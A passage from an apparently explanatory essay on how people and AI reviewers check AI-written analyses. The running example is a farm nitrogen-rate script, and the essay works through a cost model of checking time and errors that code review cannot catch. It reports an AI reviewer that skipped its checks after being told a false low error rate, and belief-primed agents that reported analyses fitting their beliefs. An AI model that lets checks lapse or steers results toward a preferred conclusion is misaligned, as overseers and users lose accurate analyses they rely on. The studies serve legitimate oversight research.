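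Passing tests can hide a programmer's lack of understanding of the code. Ten participants in Oertel and colleagues' study admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the habit as "tests pass, zap, done". The AI cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, but participants did not use the time they saved to check more.

Fluent explanations make errors harder to find by reading. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent's process was "reasonable", but a reasonable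 process can still include a wrong price or a wrong join.

The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who used the ordinary display. A grower who asks for a clearer explanation should therefore still check the code and data, using the explanation to find things to check.

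People find fewer errors when they read faster, so *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines in a session of up to two hours. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) gives a limit of about 100 statements. The nitrogen script is well within both limits. If an agent wrote 2,000 lines, reading them at 200 lines per two-hour session would take 20 hours, and few growers would spend that long checking one fertilizer rate.

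People who supervise agents also have to approve actions such as running a command or opening a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An approved command may do damage that doesn't appear in the code, so reading the code carefully afterwards doesn't make up for approving the command without a close look.

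Not every study finds that people are too trusting. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by humans. When part of the code was labelled as written by an AI, the participants looked at that part for longer, by up to 60 percent in more complex code. Their eye movements were about as thorough with or without the label. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. People may also be more careful in a laboratory, with their eyes tracked, than at the end of a working day.

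Rare errors create a different problem, because a person who has read 20 correct scripts has less reason to read the next one closely. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) saw this problem in programming courses, where current models usually solve the exercises, so in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* they put realistic bugs into correct AI answers for a class of 917 students. The students knew from a failed test that something was wrong, so the study shows how they repaired bugs rather than how many they would have noticed. The evidence that rarity makes people miss errors in AI-written code is still thin, although the concern is reasonable. Checking less when errors are rare is also sensible up to a point, and a simple calculation shows where that point is.

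### How long checking is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. A defect may or may not be in the analysis, and the longer a person looks, the likelier that person is to find one that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for the average time a reader takes to find a defect. If κ is 20 minutes, a reader has a 63 percent chance of finding the defect in the first 20 minutes. If the reader hasn't found it by then, the chance of finding it in the next 20 minutes is also 63 percent.

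These are the other quantities, with values for a nitrogen recommendation on 500 acres. Here, c is a cost, not the coefficient in the yield curve.

| Symbol | Meaning | Nitrogen case |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the analysis contains a defect | 10% |
| R | Time to repair a defect found by checking | 30 minutes |
| c | Cost of a defect that gets through | 6,000 minutes |
| q† | Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | 0.34% |
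| V* | Checking time with the lowest expected total cost | 68 minutes |

The figure of 6,000 minutes is a loss of $6,000 converted to the reader's time at $60 an hour. On the example's yield curve, the farm loses that much if the rate is wrong by about 33 pounds an acre. An error rate of 10 percent isn't pessimistic, since Claude Opus 5.5 got 18 percent of the questions wrong on the untidy files of KramaBench. The values for κ and R are assumptions.

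Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. It also brings a small chance of finding the defect, which saves c − R minutes. After V minutes, the expected saving from one more minute is

q × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ) / κ

This shrinks as V grows, because a defect that was easy to find would probably have turned up already. The reader should stop when the saving falls to one minute. If it is below one minute at the start, when V is zero, checking isn't worth beginning. The error rate at which that happens is

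q† = κ / (c − R) = 20 / (6,000 − 30) = 0.34 percent

When q is higher than this, the best checking time is

V* = κ ln(q / q†) = 20 × ln(10 / 0.335) = 68 minutes

A reader who stops after 68 minutes leaves a 0.34 percent chance that an error gets through, which is the same as q†. Lijo finds that if a better model lowered q to 1 percent, the reader should check for only 22 minutes, and the chance of an error getting through would still be 0.34 percent. Better models therefore save a careful reader time, but the work doesn't become more accurate until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

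The best checking time depends heavily on how much money is at stake. If the grower tries the new rate on 25 acres, the same error costs $300, and six minutes of checking is enough. If a defect could cost $49,000, as leaving out the corn price would, the best time is 110 minutes.

Code that is easier to check takes less time to review and goes out with fewer errors. If finding a defect took an hour on average instead of 20 minutes, the reader should spend 138 minutes, and about 1 percent of analyses would still go out with an error. Short scripts, separate steps and printed row counts help because they lower κ.

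### The cost of over-trust

A reader doesn't know q and has to rely on an estimate. Suppose the grower believes that the model errs once in 100 analyses, when it errs once in ten. Using the formula, the grower would stop reading after 22 minutes. The chance that an error gets through would then be 10 percent × e^(−22/20), or about 3.4 percent, which is ten times as high as it should be.

The grower saves 46 minutes of checking. The extra errors cost 180 minutes on average, so over-trust loses 134 minutes, or $134, per analysis. Lijo gives the general formula for this loss, where m is the number of times by which a person underestimates the error rate:

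κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Too much suspicion does less harm than too little. A grower who was certain that every script had a defect would check for 114 minutes, and would lose only 28 minutes on average compared with the ideal. Someone who doesn't know how reliable the model is should therefore assume it is less reliable than it seems.

A run of good results can't easily justify skipping the check. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.34 percent, the grower would need about 900 analyses of the same kind, all fully checked and found correct. A single farm will never collect that many, though a supplier or large cooperative might.

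Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model reviewed financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours. On that basis, checking every figure saves time on average if more than 4.5 percent of briefs are wrong.

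In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30 percent) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures reached the client. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3 percent, the reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the 40 briefs, and wrong figures in nine briefs (22.5 percent) reached the client.

The reviewer still recognised errors as well as before. Across all versions of this test, it corrected the mistake every time it looked up a line that exposed it. But it looked up lines less often, which was sensible given the false rate. A warning to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified didn't solve this. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing. A grower who uses a second model as a reviewer should therefore leave out any praise of the first and tell the reviewer to check every item, whatever the expected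 error rate.

The experiment used one AI reviewer with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave. For evidence about people, Lijo points to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Over-trust would explain the difference, but so would low stakes, because people who had little to lose from a wrong answer might check less even if they knew the error rate.

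The checking model also simplifies the job of reading code. Lijo assumes that each analysis has at most one important defect, but the nitrogen script has three. The model leaves out the time wasted on false alarms. Its main weakness is the assumption that a person can find every defect by looking longer.

The spreadsheet experiments suggest otherwise, since more than nine in ten experienced developers missed each of the hardest errors. A grower who doesn't know what `on="field"` does won't recognise a fault in that line, however long they read it, and some defects aren't in the code at all. If this grower could never recognise a third of the possible faults, the chance of an error after 68 minutes of checking would be 3.6 percent instead of 0.34 percent, and another hour would lower it only to 3.3 percent. The grower would do better to spend that hour on a known-answer test, or with a crop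 adviser who recognises different faults.

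## Errors that leave no trace in the code

A script can carry out its approved plan exactly and still give the grower a bad nitrogen rate. Once someone has corrected all three faults in the nitrogen script, reading it again will find no more errors. But the numbers in the files may be wrong, the plan may follow a rule meant for another crop, or the trial may not suit the field where the grower will use the result. Even if nobody has made a mistake, the rate may depend on a choice that another competent analyst would have made differently.

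### Wrong numbers in the files

A yield monitor is accurate only if someone has calibrated it against weighed loads. Bad calibration does little harm when the error is the same everywhere. If the monitor reads 5 percent high on every strip, the script prints 175 pounds instead of 173. If it adds ten bushels to every reading, the answer doesn't change, because the slope of the yield curve stays the same.

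An error that differs between strips is more serious. Suppose one combine harvested the North field and another harvested South, and South's monitor read 5 percent high. South had most of the high nitrogen rates, so the extra bushels would look like a response to nitrogen, and the script would print 183 pounds. If the monitor read 10 percent high, the script would print 193, which is so close to the usual 200 that the grower, following the rule, would change nothing.

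The data contain a clue. Both fields had strips at 120 and 180 pounds, and with the 5 percent error, South's yields at those rates are about nine bushels higher than North's. But better soil in South could also explain the difference. If the two fields' grain went to the elevator on separate trucks, the grower can check for the error using the elevator's scale tickets for each field's loads.

It also helps if the script fits one curve but gives each field its own baseline. The script then prints 174 pounds despite the faulty monitor. This works because the two fields shared some rates, so a grower who spreads a trial over several fields should repeat at least two rates in each.

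Soil tests can also mislead. The Western Producer's *How artificial intelligence is changing on-farm agronomy and decision-making* (2026) reports from an industry summit that soil testing is not fully standardized, and that results vary with how people take, handle and process the samples. Suppose the grower subtracts the nitrogen already in the soil from the fertilizer rate. North's samples go straight to the laboratory, while South's spend a week in a warm truck, where soil microbes go on producing nitrate. If the laboratory then reports 30 pounds an acre more than South's soil really contains, a correct script will subtract those extra 30 pounds from South's fertilizer rate, and the shortage of nitrogen will cost about $10 an acre. The data file contains only the laboratory's number, with no record of the delay that the truck's driver could have explained.

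A unit error can also occur after the calculation is finished. Suppose the adviser's software works in metric units throughout and gives the correct answer, 194 kilograms per hectare. Field to Market, a US farm-sustainability group, publishes conversion factors that make one pound per acre equal to 0.4536 × 2.471, or 1.121, kilograms per hectare. The correct rate is 194 / 1.121, or 173, pounds per acre.

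The file sent to the applicator lists 194 in a column labelled "lb/acre", so the machine puts down 194 pounds an acre, 12 percent more than the intended 173. The farm loses about $5 an acre, or $2,500 in all. An operator used to 200 pounds will see nothing odd about 194. A known-answer test would also miss the mistake, because the script's answer is right.

### A rule that belongs to another crop

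The US grain trade's standard moisture content is 15.5 percent for corn and 13 percent for soybeans. *Adjusting Crop Yield to a Standard Moisture Content*, a University of Florida guide by Mulvaney, Devkota and Singh, lists both standards, and UW–Madison Extension gives the same figures. A script written for soybeans and reused for corn would contain `(100 - 13)` where it should have `(100 - 15.5)`.

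The difference comes from how much dry grain a bushel holds. A bushel of corn weighs 56 pounds whatever its moisture, according to SDSU Extension (2019), the advisory service of South Dakota State University. At 15.5 percent moisture, it contains 47.32 pounds of dry corn, and at 13 percent it contains 48.72. A crop of 200 bushels at the corn standard therefore becomes

200 × 47.32 / 48.72 = 194 bushels

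at the soybean standard, although it is the same pile of grain.

A reviewer could easily accept the 13. The same SDSU guide recommends about 13.1 percent moisture for long-term corn storage, so a search for corn and moisture could turn up support for the wrong number. Anyone who has sold corn to an elevator would probably question it, but another language model may not, as the earlier tests of trade conventions showed.

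This mistake shrinks every yield by the same 3 percent, which lowers the recommended nitrogen rate by less than a pound. If the script used 13 percent for South and 15.5 for North, the rate would fall to 168 pounds. Even with the uniform error, though, a grower who used the same script to decide how much grain to sell in advance would underestimate a 200-bushel crop on 500 acres by about 2,900 bushels, worth nearly $13,000. A person who approves a script for one decision should therefore check it again before using its yields for another.

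The formula can be wrong even when the moisture standard is right. Mulvaney and colleagues describe a mistake that they say has led many people to report incorrect yields. At 20 percent moisture, 10,000 pounds of corn contains 8,000 pounds of dry matter. The standard 15.5 percent moisture is a share of the final weight, water included, so the corrected weight is 8,000 / 0.845, or 9,467 pounds. The mistake is to add 15.5 percent of the dry matter instead. Multiplying by 1.155 looks reasonable in a line of code, but it gives 9,240 pounds, which is 2.4 percent too low.

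Some uses of the same crop follow yet another rule. In crop insurance, according to FCSAmerica's *Corn and Soybean Moisture Adjustment Factors*, corn production falls by 0.12 percent for each tenth of a point of moisture above 15 percent, up to 30 percent. These are the results for a field that yields 200 wet bushels an acre at 20 percent moisture:

| Calculation | Bushels an acre |
|---|---|
| Trade standard, 15.5 percent | 189.3 |
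| Crop insurance adjustment | 188.0 |
| Trade standard with the common mistake | 184.8 |
| Soybean standard, 13 percent | 183.9 |

The grower needs 189.3 to compare yields with other farms and 188.0 for an insurance claim. The other two figures are wrong for corn. Mulvaney and colleagues point out that papers commonly give yields without stating whether they were adjusted for moisture, so published research doesn't always help to tell the figures apart.

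### A trial that doesn't support the conclusion

The nitrogen trial has 3,500 yield points but only seven strips. The applicator put one rate on each strip, so the 500 points from one strip are 500 measurements of a single test. If that strip has poor drainage, all 500 readings are low. A script that treats the points as independent will still print 173 pounds, but it will greatly overstate how certain that figure is.

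In the example so far, the strip averages lie exactly on the yield curve. Real strips differ for reasons that have nothing to do with nitrogen, so suppose their averages typically fall about five bushels above or below it. These are the 95 percent margins of error for the best rate:

| What the analysis counts as one test | Number of tests | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| A yield point | 3,500 | 173 ± 5 pounds |
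| A strip | 7 | 173 ± 25 pounds |

With the narrow margin, the best rate lies between 168 and 178 pounds, and the grower should clearly cut back from 200. The correct margin widens that range to between 148 and 198, so close to 200 at the upper end that the grower might gain nothing by changing. The code that fits the curve can be identical in both analyses. Choosing the right margin requires knowing how the applicator laid out the trial, which is why the grower's plan named the seven strips as the sample.

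It also matters how the grower decided which strip got which rate. Suppose the 240-pound strip ran along the best ground in South and would have yielded ten bushels more than its neighbours whatever rate it received. The script would attribute those bushels to nitrogen and print about 190 pounds. With only seven strips, random assignment could still put the highest rate on the best ground, but it would prevent the grower from doing so deliberately. The rates table is the same whether the rates were assigned at random or chosen by the grower.

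Even a well-run trial describes only one soil in one season. Suppose the grower uses its result on a field whose soil supplies 40 pounds more nitrogen an acre, perhaps after a crop of soybeans. The whole curve moves 40 pounds to the left, so the best rate falls from 173 pounds to 133, and applying 173 wastes $18 an acre. An agronomist would ask about the previous crop before recommending a rate, but the script has no column for it.

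Last year's nitrogen rate may not suit even the same field this year, because the weather differs. Derby (2004) describes how weather changes a crop's potential yield from year to year and so leads farmers to apply too much nitrogen. The study used six seasons of data on irrigated corn in North Dakota to develop a formula that predicts yield, halfway through the season, from the heat so far and the nitrogen supply. That estimate is useful to a grower who has held some nitrogen back. A script that has only last year's harvest data can't account for this year's weather.

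### Curves that fit equally well

The choice of yield curve is defensible, but it can change the best nitrogen rate more than most of the errors described so far. A quadratic rises, peaks and falls. Many agronomists instead use a curve that rises, either as a straight line or as a quadratic, and then stays flat, because nitrogen beyond what the crop needs often has no effect on yield.

Fitting three of these curves to the same seven strip averages gives three recommendations:

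| Curve | Best rate | Share of the variation in yield that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 173 pounds | 100% |
| Quadratic, then flat | 168 pounds | 99.9% |
| Straight line, then flat | 138 pounds | 99.2% |

The quadratic fits perfectly only because the invented yields were calculated from a quadratic. The line that rises and then goes flat is within seven bushels of every strip average. If yields on real strips vary by five bushels for other reasons, seven strips aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

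Most of the variation in the table comes from the large rise in yield between the unfertilized strip and the others, and all three curves follow it closely. The best rate is the point at which more nitrogen stops paying for itself, and it depends on the top of the curve, where yield has almost stopped rising. A difference of a bushel or two there moves the best rate by many pounds. A curve can therefore fit the yields very well and still give a poor estimate of the best rate.

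The classic study of this problem is Cerrato and Blackmer's *Comparison of Models for Describing; Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Fertilizer* (1990). They fitted five curves (the three in the table, an exponential and a square-root curve) to data from 12 site-years, or combinations of a place and a season, each with ten nitrogen rates. All five fitted equally well by R², the usual measure of how much variation a curve explains, and gave similar maximum yields. But at the same prices, their average best nitrogen rates ranged from 128 to 379 kilograms per hectare, or about 114 to 338 pounds an acre.

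Cerrato and Blackmer's statistical tests showed that the quadratic, the most commonly used of the five curves, did not describe the yields properly and tended to recommend too much nitrogen. The quadratic-plus-plateau, a quadratic that goes flat, did best. Bullock and Bullock (1994), in *Quadratic and Quadratic-Plus-Plateau Models for Predicting Optimal Nitrogen Rate of Corn*, compared those two curves on 10 to 12 years of Illinois data and found a systematic bias in the quadratic at both locations and for both crop sequences. At the time, the University of Illinois based its nitrogen recommendations on quadratic curves.

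This is a problem for the nitrogen script, which fits a quadratic. A programmer who reads `np.polyfit(..., 2)` sees a correct call to a standard function. An agronomist who knows this research would want to compare the quadratic with at least a version that levels off at the top. In this trial, switching to that version lowers the answer by only about six pounds, but switching to a straight line that levels off lowers it by 35.

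The mistake also costs a different amount in each direction. If yield follows the quadratic and the grower applies 138 pounds, the farm loses $14 an acre. If yield levels off at 138 pounds and the grower applies 173, the extra nitrogen costs $21 an acre and earns nothing. The grower can't use the code or R² to choose between the rates, but can see that more trial strips would be worth having here.

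### Agents that reach opposite conclusions

When several analyses are acceptable, people tend to prefer the one that supports what they already believe. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. The study used four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, all the agents worked from the same data, but half received a short statement of one belief and half received a statement of the opposing belief.

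The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody told them to reach a particular result. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. With 20 agents for each belief, the experiment produced 160 reports.

Agents that favoured tougher immigration laws tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while agents that favoured looser laws tended to report the opposite. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had studied the same survey. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship from the data.

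According to the agents' records, those with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Then two of them saw nearly the same slightly negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable, but over ten rounds such decisions moved the two groups' results apart, and at the end the agents tended to pick results that suited their beliefs.

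The same thing could happen on the farm without any dishonesty. Suppose the grower expects an answer near 200 pounds, sees 173, and asks the model whether it should have handled the poor ground differently. After several such requests the answer may well be 190, even though there was a good reason for each change. Saving the first complete analysis and counting the later ones helps.

Review caught few problems. GPT-5.4, acting as the reviewer, passed 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field also judged each of 40 reports, without being told that an AI had written the analyses. A majority of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78 percent).

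These figures don't mean that 86 or 78 percent of the scripts were correct. The reviewers never saw the code. They saw a structured summary of each analysis, with details such as the sample, variables and statistical method, so they could not have spotted a faulty join. Another agent had already checked each script's statistical method and fixed it if necessary. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the average reviewer passed only 69 percent. So the study shows that analyses with opposing conclusions can both look sound in a written description, which is all that most readers see of a published analysis.

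The set-up probably exaggerates the problem for an ordinary user. The agents had to try 100 models and vary them deliberately, and their instructions restated their beliefs in every round. Someone who asks for only one analysis gives an agent much less opportunity to search for a result that fits its beliefs. The similar results in the first round support this.

### Measuring how unusual an analysis is

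Miao and colleagues propose a remedy, the m-value, where m stands for multiverse. A p-value takes the method of analysis as given. The m-value instead keeps the data fixed and considers the other methods that an analyst could have used. It is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the one in the report:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the result) and (share at or above it)

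Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the nitrogen trial, and six of them give a recommended rate of 138 pounds or less. The m-value of 138 pounds is then 2 × 6/200, or 0.06. Few acceptable analyses give a rate that low, so the adviser who recommends it should explain why. A rate in the middle of the range would have an m-value close to 1.

To get the range of results, the researchers use a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap, in which they run many agents with different beliefs, or with none, and keep every analysis that passes review. For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed. Of these, 71 percent gave a negative estimate and most of the rest gave a positive one. The middle 95 percent of the results covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own confidence interval, so the choice of method added much more uncertainty than a reader would have guessed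 from any single report.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by human teams with this range and found that 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05. Among the statistically significant analyses, the share was 40 percent. They read this as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also be because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that was missing from the agents' collection.

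One agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and all the runs for one question cost about $100. That is affordable for a grower choosing a nitrogen rate with thousands of dollars at stake, though the grower would also need someone to set up the agents and decide which analyses are acceptable.

A low m-value shows only that a result is unusual among the analyses the agents produced. Other agents or instructions could produce a different set of analyses, although rebuilding the original set with GPT-5.4 gave very similar rankings. The typical analysis can also be wrong. If most agents fitted a quadratic because it is the most common choice, the rate from a better curve would look extreme, even though Cerrato and Blackmer's result would count against the quadratic. Every agent would also use the same readings from South's faulty yield monitor, so the m-value can't reveal bad data.

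### The cull of 2001

Farmers faced a far more serious dispute of this kind in 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, struck 2,026 British farms. Officials had the livestock on those farms killed, along with animals on about 8,570 others where they had not confirmed the disease, according to *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009). The most controversial measure was the contiguous cull, which required the slaughter of susceptible animals on every farm next to an infected one within 48 hours.

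Mathematical models of the epidemic supported that policy. Donaldson, who opposed the policy at the time, ran the Pirbright laboratory that diagnosed the disease and was a member of the government's scientific advisory group. *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016) mainly criticises an early model from Imperial College London. That model ignored which species each farm kept, although cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how easily they catch it. It also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and then gave off virus at the maximum rate until the animals were killed.

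Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, add that the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics and on inaccurate livestock population figures. They also argue that the cull came too late to matter, because a ban on moving livestock and the slaughter of infected herds had brought the spread under control a week before the contiguous cull began. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* presents the episode as a warning about "unvalidated predictive models".

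The policy has serious defenders. Soon after the epidemic, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College said in Scientific American's *Aggressive Culling Could Have Saved More Animals from Foot and Mouth* that a new analysis of the outbreak showed a clear need for rapid and complete contiguous culling. In 2009, Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic with a different model that accounted for the number of sheep and cattle on each farm. In their simulations, fewer farms lost livestock when the policy included the contiguous cull, and the best national policy was to cull every neighbouring farm. In practice, officials never carried out the cull completely.

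The defenders acknowledged gaps in the data. The national records gave each farm a single location, usually the farmhouse, so the modellers had to estimate which farms were neighbours. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) lists 188,496 farms with livestock, of which only 142,496 were in the June 2000 census. The list of infected farms was also uncertain, because vets often identified the disease by its symptoms. Laboratories later tested samples from 1,720 of those cases and confirmed 76.7 percent.

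The same study tested how well the model could predict which individual farms would be infected. Starting from the situation on 23 February, it correctly identified only 12 percent of the farms that went on to report infection. Two runs of the model agreed with each other on only 13.5 percent, because chance largely determines where a virus spreads next. The researchers concluded that the model was about as accurate as it could be. This is a fair defence of the model's general form, but they had fitted it to the 2001 epidemic afterwards, so the result doesn't show that the early model was a sound basis for decisions in March of that year.

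Checking the code could not have settled the argument. A reviewer could have confirmed that the Imperial model treated a whole herd as infectious at once, but it took a virologist to judge how wrong that was. Two virologists were present, but Donaldson recalls that for long periods they only watched while the modellers talked. It is also impossible to rerun the epidemic without the cull. Mansley and colleagues have good evidence that the spread had already peaked, but that doesn't prove how fast it would have declined. The simulations address that question, but they rely on a model of how the disease spreads. Donaldson estimates that about 6.5 million animals died, while *Use and abuse of mathematical models* puts the number at about ten million.

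### What helps, and what remains

The grower can find many of these errors with records that take minutes to keep, if someone starts them before the analysis. A model can't determine from a table of yields when the yield monitor was calibrated.

| Source of the error | What to record or do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and samples | Log each calibration, keep scale tickets by field, and note how and when each soil sample reached the laboratory | The monitor drifts between calibrations |
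| Units | Put the unit in every column name, such as `n_rate_lb_ac`, and print it beside the final rate | Someone copies the number into a machine with other settings |
| Conventions | Write down each standard and where it came from, and ask a grain buyer or crop adviser to read the list | Everyone involved shares the same mistake |
| The trial | Keep a map of the strips with the soil, the previous crop and how the grower assigned the rates | The next season is unlike the last |
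| Defensible choices | List the acceptable analyses in advance and report all their results | The best method isn't on the list |

A physical check is the best protection against a mistake in units. At 173 pounds an acre, the applicator should have used 17,300 pounds of nitrogen after 100 acres. If it has used 19,400, the operator can stop with 400 acres left, without knowing anything about the script.

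Local knowledge is most useful before the plan is final. The Western Producer expects agronomists to spend less time preparing recommendations and more time testing them against conditions on the ground. An adviser who sees only the finished rate may accept it, because 168, 173 and 190 pounds are all plausible. If shown the strip map, the same adviser might remember that one end of South floods.

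Reporting several analyses side by side shows which parts of a decision depend on the method. All three curves put the best rate at least 25 pounds below the usual 200, so the choice of curve affects how far to cut but not whether to cut. An adviser who reported only the 138 or only the 173 would have hidden this from the grower. The check strips at the old rate, described earlier, can then show whether the cut has gone badly wrong.

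Some uncertainty remains because the trial is small. With seven strips, the margin of error is 25 pounds, and an error that large costs about $3,500 across the farm. With 28 strips, the margin would fall to about nine pounds and the cost to less than $500.
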